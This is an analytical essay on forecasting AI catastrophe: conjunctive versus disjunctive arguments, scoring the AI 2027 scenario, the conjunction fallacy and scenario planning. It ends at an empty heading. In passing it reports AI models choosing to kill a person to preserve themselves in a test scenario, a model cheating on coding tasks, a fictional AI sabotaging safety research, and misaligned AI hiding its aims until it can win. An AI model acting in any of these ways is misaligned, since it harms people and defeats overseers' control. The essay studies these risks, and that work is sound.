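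Soares had already argued for convergence in another way in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). People often told him that catastrophe seemed to require an improbable series of events. He thought the reverse was true: "Saving the world requires threading the needle; destroying the world is the default." He put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI, excluding misuse, above 90% within our lifetimes.

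A conjunctive argument holds only if all of its claims are true, while a disjunctive one holds if any of them is. Soares's argument is conjunctive about survival, so it is disjunctive about catastrophe. If survival requires A, B and C, then the failure of any one of them brings catastrophe.

He lists more than a dozen requirements. For example, at least one leading organisation needs enough time to build and deploy a safe system. Its researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under immense pressure. The organisation also has to avoid leaking the technology to less careful groups.

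Soares anticipated the objection that these requirements are correlated and agreed that they are. As in the 20-step story, a shared cause, here humanity's general competence, can make it much more likely that all the requirements are met.

Soares accepted that listing more problems could never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's future competence. He thought that chance was small, citing the US government's response to COVID, including its ban on private testing. His long list therefore depends heavily on this one judgement, and he said that being wrong about it could undermine his whole argument.

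A commenter called titotal raised a different objection, that the post assumed, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to beat. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed some 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. He called this a strong hint about science and engineering, but not a proof.

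MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defends the assumption with another disjunctive argument. It argues that AI could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of them might be enough to outperform humans quickly. But as with the ten safety schemes that relied on the same fact, many advantages would add little probability if they all depended on one thing, such as whether fast thinking can make up for slow laboratory experiments.

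### Multiplying the steps

The opposite method lists the steps that catastrophe requires and multiplies their probabilities. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, and the probability of each is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

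In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland gave his own figures for the same premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% |
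| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six together | about 5% | 30% |

None of Lifland's figures is more than twice Carlsmith's, but his overall estimate is almost six times as high. Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

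Carlsmith's 5% is the probability of a very large cluster of paths rather than of a single story, because the six premises whose probabilities he multiplies don't specify who builds the systems or how those systems gain power. If most paths to catastrophe go through all six premises, a low probability for the cluster is much stronger evidence that the total risk is low than a low probability for one story would be.

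Some power-seeking scenarios don't fit all six premises, which is why Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound. For example, someone without a strong incentive to build a dangerous system might build one out of scientific curiosity. He thought he would add a percentage point or two for such scenarios. Lifland put the chance of an existential catastrophe by any AI route at roughly 35–40%, which is 5 to 10 points above his total for the six premises.

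Such lists can also make the risk look too small. Carlsmith himself warned that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true. By the fifth premise, AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage in a world that had strong reasons to prevent it. A forecaster who still pictures today's world at that point will probably give the next step too low a probability.

The number of steps can also change the total. A forecaster who is nearly certain of every premise but won't go above 90% on any of them will get 53% from six premises, and 28% if each is split in two. Carlsmith tested for this by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also warned that a shorter list can hide necessary steps. When he tried low and high values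 for the six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Lifland also thought the list led readers to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when the real task is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. He suggested working backwards from stable, safe states, as strategy game players think about positions from which they can expect to win. Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems, but thought that estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would bring in too many other questions, such as how people might misuse AI that works as intended.

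### When one safeguard is enough

Survival can also come about in several ways. A critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists five things that could each prevent AI from wiping out or disempowering humanity. The reviewer gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and a 70% chance that researchers solve the problem if it doesn't. If all three fail, the reviewer gives a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down and, if that fails too, a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity. On these estimates, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

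The reviewer also points out that if each safeguard had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail would be only 59%. The arithmetic is right, but the argument has the same weakness as a long list of steps to catastrophe. Adding a sixth safeguard at 90% would reduce the figure to 53%, even if it gave no protection beyond what the other five gave.

The reviewer says each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, but the figures might not adjust enough for those failures. If ordinary training produced dangerous systems, that would suggest the problem was hard, so researchers would be less likely to solve it by other means. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 30%, would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 9%.

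The chance of catastrophe depends most on which safeguards can replace each other. Suppose a safe future could come about in two ways. Researchers could make AI safe, which requires four things to go right, each with a 70% chance. Or governments could stop its development, which requires three things, each with a 60% chance. If all seven are independent, the first way has a 24% chance of working and the second has a 22% chance, so the chance that at least one works is 40%. Treating all seven as necessary would put the chance of a safe future at 5%, while treating any one of them as enough would put it above 99.9%.

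Even the pessimists' arguments allow more than one way to avoid catastrophe. The conclusion of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* depends on there being no breakthrough in either alignment or global coordination. Soares noted that sufficiently good technical solutions might make good global coordination unnecessary. He and the reviewer disagree partly about how many real alternatives humanity has and partly about how likely each is to work, and calling an argument conjunctive or disjunctive doesn't settle either question.

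### Does a forecaster have to explain how?

Sceptics often ask how exactly AI systems would kill everyone or take control. They are right to want an example, because the probability of catastrophe is zero if no workable route exists, and describing one can show that the claim is at least coherent. But finding a flaw in that example may not much reduce the total probability across all routes.

Suppose a hostile AI system has ten possible routes to power, each with an independent 50% chance of being workable. If it had to pick one at random, it would succeed half the time. If a critic then proved that one of the ten was impossible, its chance would fall to 45%. But if the system could find and use any workable route, its chance would start at 99.9% and fall only to 99.8%. The critic would lower the chance much more by ruling out something that all ten routes need. For example, if they all required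 secret factories, showing that secret factories were impossible would reduce the system's chance to zero.

The most useful answers to "how exactly" therefore describe types of routes and what they have in common. Carlsmith lists several types, including paying or blackmailing people, influencing politics and developing weapons. He also points out that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments however fast an AI can think, which could constrain many of these routes.

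Yudkowsky and Soares tell one detailed story, which takes up the second of their book's three parts. In their online *Resources for Part II*, they write that it "isn't a prediction" and warn readers not to fixate on one narrative. Quirk thought the story was easy to criticise and that the book's argument didn't depend on it. He worried that readers who found a mistake in the plot might think they had refuted the whole book. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give an example without predicting that it will happen, but they can't count its vividness as evidence for their conclusion.

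It is harder to say whether any evidence could count against the conclusion. Barnett and colleagues say a theory of how AI training works should make predictions about existing systems, and they call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining new evidence after the fact rather than predicting it.

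The main problem here is the difficulty of testing the forecast, not the missing route. Anyone can test the claim that Stockfish will win, without predicting a single move, by playing a hundred games against it. Nobody can run a hundred transitions to superintelligence, so people have to use weaker systems to test the reasons for expecting different paths to converge on the same outcome. One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, and that logical arguments can still justify concern. That may be true, but a forecaster who relies on this reply gives up much of the evidence that could have supported near-certainty.

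### Which evidence bears on convergence?

Evidence about whether a particular pathogen would spread, which company is leading, or whether a milestone arrives in 2027 or 2029 can refute one story while barely changing the probability of catastrophe. Evidence about convergence concerns what most routes to catastrophe share, such as whether AI systems keep the goals their developers intended as they become more powerful, and whether people can correct them when they don't.

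The two sides disagree about what today's systems show on both points. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in several AI models that chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario, and in one that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answered in November 2025 that such behaviour was rare and looked distinctly human. They also argued that developers had made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them.

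If developers can keep correcting failures as they appear, many routes to catastrophe become less likely at once. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because its developers won't survive a mistake to learn from it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which systems can resist control in some situations but not in others. Carlsmith thought corrections after early failures might well be enough, but could fail if capabilities grew very quickly or if misaligned systems behaved well until they had a good chance of winning. Successful fixes to weak systems are therefore real but not decisive evidence against the view that many paths converge on catastrophe.

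A forecast can also be tested before its outcome is known, even if it doesn't specify a path to that outcome. Carlsmith's fourth premise includes a threshold of $1 trillion of damage from AI systems seeking power, whoever builds them and whatever methods they use. If the first four premises came true, the probability of existential catastrophe would rise from about 5% to 38% on his original figures, and from 30% to 76% on Lifland's. If highly capable planning systems were in wide use for decades without causing damage close to that threshold, both men would have good reason to lower their estimates.

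## Which of the three did AI 2027 narrate, and how can such a story be scored?

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. They have explained in some detail how they chose what to put in it, so readers can compare the scenario with the three readings of "mainline". The scenario also contains many dated claims that people can already check.

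In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. By early 2027 its systems can do nearly all of its programming, and China steals a copy of the best one. OpenBrain's AI then improves so quickly that by about the end of the year it is far better than people at every mental task. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, AI systems end up running almost everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and its AI stays loyal, though a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

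According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance.

### How the date became 2027

Work on the first draft began in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that training them much more on such tasks might be enough. Kokotajlo also couldn't find a benchmark whose trend suggested AI would still fall short of the top score after 2027.

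Lifland's median at the time was 2038, so the date was not a compromise between his view and Kokotajlo's. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median had come down to 2031 by publication, while Kokotajlo's had moved later, to 2028, in February 2025. Kokotajlo said he changed it mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much AI systems would still have to learn after mastering the benchmarks.

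The team considered moving the whole story back by a year. Kokotajlo later explained that they didn't because it would have taken a lot of time and wouldn't really have changed the story's implications. They would have rewritten it if their timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander wrote that they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and it would be "annoying to change".

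The date was at first one author's median and later his mode, though the text did not change. Lifland said that almost everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. Alexander, whose median was later, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

### What the story narrates

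The writers called *AI 2027* their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy, but also that it showed only one of many possible futures. In a launch note, Kokotajlo hoped it would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare. The writers worked through the scenario one period at a time, scrapped it and started again many times, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

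Lifland's account suggests that different parts of the story make different claims:

| Part of the story | How the writers chose it | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| The year | Kokotajlo's median in early 2024 and his modal year at publication | The mode, but only of the date |
| Main turns, such as misaligned AI and growing government involvement | The answer they thought most likely on each question | A cluster |
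| Details, such as the AI's exact goals | Specific guesses that they considered unlikely one by one | None of the three |
| The race ending | Where the story led when they first wrote it | One path from the cluster |
| The slowdown ending | A more hopeful branch, added afterwards | None of the three |

The main plot turns in AI 2027 most resemble a mainline. They describe a cluster of similar paths, which the details only illustrate. "The AI is misaligned and the government gets involved" covers a huge number of paths, and the writers thought each half was likely, but a reader would need a probability for both together to know how much of the future the cluster covers.

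The two endings aren't equally likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They tried to write a good ending in which people had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. The slowdown ending therefore depends on a short delay being enough. Max Harms, in his review for MIRI, considered the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

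AI 2027 as a whole is best read as one path from a cluster its writers considered likely, set near the earliest date that most of them would have called typical. It was not a median world by the time it was published.

### Was the date misleading?

A reader later asked Lifland why the team hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, between his median and Kokotajlo's. The reader found using the most likely year a little disingenuous and feared that the public would dismiss the whole warning once 2027 had passed. Lifland answered that using the most likely year was fine as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers were open about it. He said the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that he preferred giving one person the final say to designing a story by committee. He added that it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between their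 views.

Alexander's "80th percentile fast" passes the first test, since it puts the date at about the 20th percentile. The second test is more doubtful. Kokotajlo has pointed out that the scenario's first footnote mentioned his later median, and Alexander discussed it in his launch post. But few readers look for a probability distribution in a story's footnotes, the year is in the title, and the writers added a plain explanation to the foreword only in November 2025.

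Another reader defended the early date by arguing that people should hear about a serious danger that might arrive soon, even if it probably won't. That is a good reason to publish a fast scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario's date a best estimate. A writer with this purpose has even more reason to state the median date as well.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that press coverage had confused modes with medians, and that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that its writers were once confident about 2027. The project called the comparisons of modes with medians wrong but "tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

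### What counts as a success?

A detailed story will almost certainly contain some errors, so one predicted event that doesn't happen doesn't refute the forecast behind it. Counting the events that did happen isn't enough to score the forecast either, because some may have been obvious.

A fair test starts with separate claims and a probability for each. Suppose a writer considers each of a story's ten claims 70% likely, and seven come true. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The writer scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Someone who gave every claim 50% would score 0.25. But if a critic treats all ten claims as certainties, the story scores 0.30, worse than even odds, although the writer's probabilities matched the share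 of claims that came true.

The test also needs a rival forecast. If the writer gives a claim 95%, a sceptic gives it 90%, and it comes true, an observer's odds in favour of the writer should rise by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the writer gives another claim 40%, the sceptic gives it 5%, and it comes true, those odds should rise by a factor of eight. It would take nearly 40 independent successes like the first to match that. If the 40% claim proves false, the odds should fall by about a third.

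Many claims in *AI 2027* count for little when scoring it as a forecast. For example, one passage describes a company training its AI to follow a written document of rules and goals. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that this was already true when *AI 2027* was published and calls it an easy prediction.

The grader also has to decide beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as correct. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, placed US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten noted that both happened in late 2022. The predictions were correct if the claim was that these things would happen by those dates, but not if it was about the exact year.

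The same applies to the date in the newer scenario. If AI takes over AI research in 2029, the story will have the wrong year, but Kokotajlo's median forecast at publication will have been off by only about a year. A fair comparison of him and his critics would use the probability each had put on 2029.

### The writers' own grading

Most of the numbers in *AI 2027* are single values without probabilities, so the writers couldn't give it a Brier score. In February 2026, they instead estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means progress is exactly on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. Their method was to write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events were roughly following it. If so, they would adjust the timing of the rest of the forecast to match.

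Some of the results were:

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

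The AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, with a range of 58–66% depending on how it combined the categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than AI capabilities. This choice is reasonable, but it changes the result by up to 26 percentage points.

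In the story, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence lasts from about January to December 2027, or roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress ran at 65% of that speed, the takeoff would last from month 32 to month 51 (dividing both numbers by 0.65), or late 2027 to mid-2029. The writers expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

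One of the measures was METR's time horizon, which is the length of programming task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the scenario's timelines model, and this comparison is the better test of what the writers meant to predict. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error, but that comparison better tests the prediction readers saw.

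Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was even harder to grade. Kokotajlo later said that it had scored only 17% mainly because they had overestimated the speedup that already existed in early 2025. Suppose a forecaster expects the speedup to rise from 1.3 to 1.5 times, but it really rises from 1.1 to 1.3. The rise is as large as predicted, yet a grader who measures from the forecaster's starting point will find no progress. One of the writers said in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

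In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. He calculated that at that speed an AI company would reach the Automated Coder milestone in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%. But the second grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark scores (including the disappointing SWE-bench Verified result) and the late-2025 figures for computing power, which the first had covered. Dropping old items makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it may account for some of the apparent acceleration.

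### What the pace leaves out

A pace score can show whether revenue, benchmark results and similar measures are ahead of the story or behind it, but not whether the story predicts the right outcome. If revenue is ahead of schedule and AI speeds up research less than expected, a reader might conclude from the average that the same future is arriving a little late, when the two results could be signs of a different future.

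The story's most important turning points also barely affect the average. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research into one national effort. The August update found no sign that this had happened. Later in the story, the vote on slowing down is difficult because China is close behind OpenBrain, so this miss could matter more to the ending than a late benchmark score. By contrast, the writers thought their early-2026 chapter on automated programming had been very accurate.

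One reader described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which progress is fairly normal until early 2027 and another in which it then makes a huge jump. Accurate predictions in the first story are only weak evidence for the second, because many people who reject the jump also expected AI to keep improving. Another reader, commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, pointed out that nobody can yet grade the claims about alignment the way they can grade claims about benchmark scores.

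Most independent gradings are informal. *Checking in on AI-2027* reported a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, while AI 2027's writers recorded 74.5% for the same model. It called a later model's 82% in late September remarkably close to the predicted 85%. A reader replied that the scenario had come out only about four months before August, so even a month's delay meant that progress was 20–25% slower than predicted. In March 2026, someone asked ChatGPT for an updated pace and got 70%, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since ChatGPT had started from the AI Futures Project's own figure of 65%.

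In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the AI Futures Project, AI Digest and Epoch AI analysed a survey of predictions for 2025 that can be compared with AI 2027. Like AI 2027, the respondents expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas the scenario was only slightly too low for OpenAI. This suggests that the scenario's writers understood the business better than most forecasters, at least over nine months, though the two revenue questions weren't identical.

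A sharper comparison will be possible at the end of 2027. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic who thought the scenario was "way off" predicted that AI still wouldn't be meaningfully improving itself by then and that nothing particularly scary would have happened. Higher benchmark scores and growing revenue would fit both predictions, but the forecasts differ on whether AI will start to drive its own development. Scoring the sceptic's prediction still requires a definition of "meaningfully" and someone to judge it, preferably settled before the outcome is known.

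## What do planners lose by preparing for one narrated path?

Planners who prepare for one narrated path can easily overestimate its probability. Even if they get the probability right, they may choose measures that do less good than others they could afford, and they may pass up projects that would help only in a different future. But detailed stories are still useful because they can reveal problems in a plan that nobody had noticed.

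### Why detail makes a story more convincing

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both a Russian invasion of Poland and this suspension would happen that year.

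The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and the invasion together, even though adding the invasion can't make the forecast more probable. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. The forecasters also gave a higher probability to a 30% drop in American oil consumption when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%) than when it didn't (0.22%).

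Undergraduates made the same mistake when Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 of them how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% when the question gave no cause for the flood and 3.1% when it said an earthquake in California caused it.

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A diplomatic break seems quite likely after an invasion, so people overestimate the probability of the whole story by giving too little weight to the probability of the invasion itself. Someone who reads an AI scenario in which each step follows naturally from the last could make the same mistake, even though a story with 20 steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has a probability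 of only about 1.2%.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But many people make the mistake even when they can see both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had a heart attack and were over 55. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group.

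When the question asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% of students made the mistake. The figure fell to 11% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A planner can use this method by imagining 100 futures and asking in how many of them AI systems take over, then in how many they do so after a cyberattack. The second number should never be larger than the first.

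Asking for counts may not reliably prevent the mistake, though. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* repeated an earlier study, with 1,032 participants and short descriptions of two fictional people, Linda and James. Asking for numbers of people didn't remove the mistake for Linda, and the mistake didn't occur at all for James. This suggests that the effect depends on the details of the question.

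Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, even when people don't imagine a chain of causes leading to it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to also explain the imagined result made no further difference.

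The effect was less consistent in Carroll's other experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record. In a later football experiment by other researchers, writing about one team's victory changed the expectations of people who supported neither team, but fans still tended to expect the result they wanted. An AI scenario may likewise have the most influence on readers who don't already have a strong view.

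Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can imagine it. This could affect a scenario's writers even more than its readers, because the writers spend much longer imagining it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post from October 2025, warns that writers who work out one future in detail may find it easier to picture than futures they haven't written about, and so overestimate its probability.

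None of these experiments used anything like *AI 2027*, a long story with footnotes and supporting forecasts. They suggest that such a story could make readers overestimate its probability, but they don't show by how much. In Istanbul the average estimate was more than three times as high with the invasion as without it, but both figures were below 1%. That ratio can't apply to an estimate that starts at 60%, because tripling it would exceed 100%.

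### Do several scenarios help?

There is little evidence that planners do better when given several stories instead of one. Companies had used scenario planning for decades when Phadnis and colleagues (2017) looked for experiments on whether it affects managers' judgment. They found only three, all with students as subjects. Two of these measured how scenarios affect confidence, and they reached opposite conclusions.

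Schoemaker, whose 1993 paper reported one of these, thought scenarios might help by using one bias to counteract another. People asked for a range of possible values tend to make it too narrow because they are overconfident. A vivid story about an extreme outcome makes that outcome seem more likely than it is, which could persuade them to widen the range. If so, scenarios can improve a planner's overall sense of uncertainty while making their probability for each story less accurate. A government could reasonably use scenarios to decide how many kinds of emergency to prepare for, but it should get its probabilities some other way.

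In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long‐range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis and colleagues report three experiments in which experts judged investments in their own field. The experts thought better of an investment after using a scenario in which it was useful, and worse of it after using one in which it wasn't. Using several scenarios didn't make them more or less confident overall.

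The choice of scenarios can affect which measures look good. Planners who read four scenarios about sudden AI takeovers and one about gradual decline may favour defences against takeovers, even if they think gradual decline is more likely.

Extra scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on product demand, participants who read a best-case and a worst-case scenario alongside past sales figures made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions than those who saw only the sales figures. They seemed to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. Someone planning for AI could make a similar mistake by switching to the fast scenario after an impressive new model and to the slow one after a disappointing model.

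In the experiments in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, people who came up with more than one explanation were more willing to delay a decision and look for information. But there was also evidence that having several good explanations could have the opposite effect, by making more data seem unnecessary.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report from the British government's science office, GO-Science, contains five stories built by combining six major uncertainties about AI in different ways. The stories leave out any response from the British government so that officials can add a proposed policy to each one and see what would change.

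Testing a policy against the five stories can show that it would fail badly in one of them, but not how much good it would do on average, because the stories overlap and GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each. To calculate an average, officials would need categories that cover every possible future without overlapping, and a probability for each category. The experiments by Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that officials should test every policy against all five stories, since an official who uses only one is likely to judge the policy by how well it does in that story.

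### What the wrong plan costs

Planners can make a bad choice even if every probability they use is right. Suppose the forecaster with the six-path table advises a government that can afford one of three plans. Plan X defends against path A, a sudden seizure of power. Plan Y helps people keep control of the economy, the military and politics, which they lose on paths B, C and D. The mixed plan does some of both.

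The next table shows how often each plan would avert a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Averted on path A (22%) | Averted on paths B to D (40%) | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 5% | 15.2 points |
| Y | 5% | 50% | 21.1 points |
| Mixed | 35% | 35% | 21.7 points |

The fall in total risk is the probability of each group of paths multiplied by the share of catastrophes averted there, summed across the groups. For plan X, this is 0.22 × 60% + 0.40 × 5%, or 15.2 percentage points. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 62% to 46.8% with plan X, 40.9% with plan Y and 40.3% with the mixed plan.

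A government that prepares for the modal path, path A, will choose plan X because it works best on that path, but will give up 6.5 percentage points of safety compared with the mixed plan. If it prepares for the most probable cluster, gradual loss of control, it will choose plan Y and give up only 0.6 points.

The median world in this table is path D, loss of control through political dependence. A government that prepared for path D alone would also choose plan Y, so it would lose just as little here. But suppose it could also buy a fourth plan, which averts 80% of catastrophes on path D and does nothing on the others. That plan would look best to a government preparing only for path D, but it would reduce the total risk by only 10.4 points, less than any of the other three plans.

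Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources, has a measure for this kind of loss called the value of the stochastic solution. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) To find it, a planner works out which plan is best for one assumed future and calculates how well that plan does on average across all the possible futures. The planner then finds the plan with the best average and takes the difference:

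value of the stochastic solution = average result of the best plan for all futures − average result of the best plan for one assumed future

In the usual version, every uncertain quantity in the assumed future has its mean value. Suppose a town expects one flood, with an 80% chance of water one metre high and a 20% chance of water five metres high. The mean height is 1.8 metres. A wall costs $1 million per metre of height, and a flood that gets over it does $30 million of damage.

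A 1.8-metre wall costs $1.8 million and leaves a 20% chance of $30 million in damage, so its average total cost is $7.8 million. A five-metre wall costs $5 million and keeps out either flood. The value of the stochastic solution is therefore $2.8 million, the average amount the town would lose by preparing for a flood height that can't occur. If it built a wall for the most likely flood instead, the average cost would be $7 million, which is $2 million more than the five-metre wall.

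The six paths have no mean, so planners have to assume one of them. If they assume the most probable path, the value of the stochastic solution is 21.7 − 15.2, or 6.5 points. This value can never be negative, because the best plan for the assumed path can't do better than the best plan overall. It is zero if the best plan for the assumed path is also the best overall.

The government can gain these 6.5 points without learning anything new about AI. If it also knew which path was coming before it chose, it would pick plan X for path A and plan Y for paths B, C and D, reducing the total risk by 33.2 points. No one can provide a perfect forecast, but having one would add another 11.5 points, which is more than the government can gain by using its present forecast well.

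### How much do the exact probabilities matter?

The mixed plan's lead over plan Y is tiny and depends on the exact probabilities. If the total chance of catastrophe stays at 62% but path A's share of it varies, plan Y is best when path A's probability is below about 21%, the mixed plan is best between about 21% and 34%, and plan X is best above that. The forecaster's estimate of 22% is barely inside the middle range.

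The mixed plan also has an advantage for a government that doesn't trust such figures, because it reduces the risk by 21.7 points however the 62% is divided. Plan X or plan Y could reduce it by as little as 3.1 points if all the catastrophes were of the kind that plan does little to prevent. A cautious government might therefore prefer the mixed plan even if its best estimate slightly favoured plan Y.

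But a mixed plan isn't always better. Suppose gradual loss of control is much harder to prevent, perhaps because it has so many causes. Plan Y now prevents only 20% of catastrophes on paths B, C and D, and the mixed plan prevents 14% of them. Plan X then reduces total risk the most, by 15.2 points, compared with 13.3 for the mixed plan and 9.1 for plan Y.

Preparing for the most probable path is now the right choice, even though the probabilities haven't changed. A government that prepared for the most probable cluster would choose plan Y and lose 6.1 points. Plan Y would have to avert about 35% of the catastrophes on paths B, C and D to match plan X.

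Planners need to know how much they can change each future as well as how likely it is. A measure with an 80% chance of preventing catastrophe on a path to catastrophe that has a probability of 5% reduces the total risk by 4 percentage points. If the path's probability is 50% but the measure has only a 5% chance of working, the reduction is 2.5 points. Scenario writers usually write much more about what will happen than about what each measure would achieve.

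Some precautions are worth taking even if the scenario that prompted them is unlikely. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which it couldn't rely on Enron for growth, and reduced its dependence on the company. When Enron collapsed in 2001, the credit union survived.

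The managers only had to see that depending less on Enron would be worth the cost if something went wrong, not that Enron would probably collapse. This one success can't show how often scenario planning helps, though, because writers are less likely to cover a credit union that spent money on a danger that never appeared.

### Planning for an unknown date

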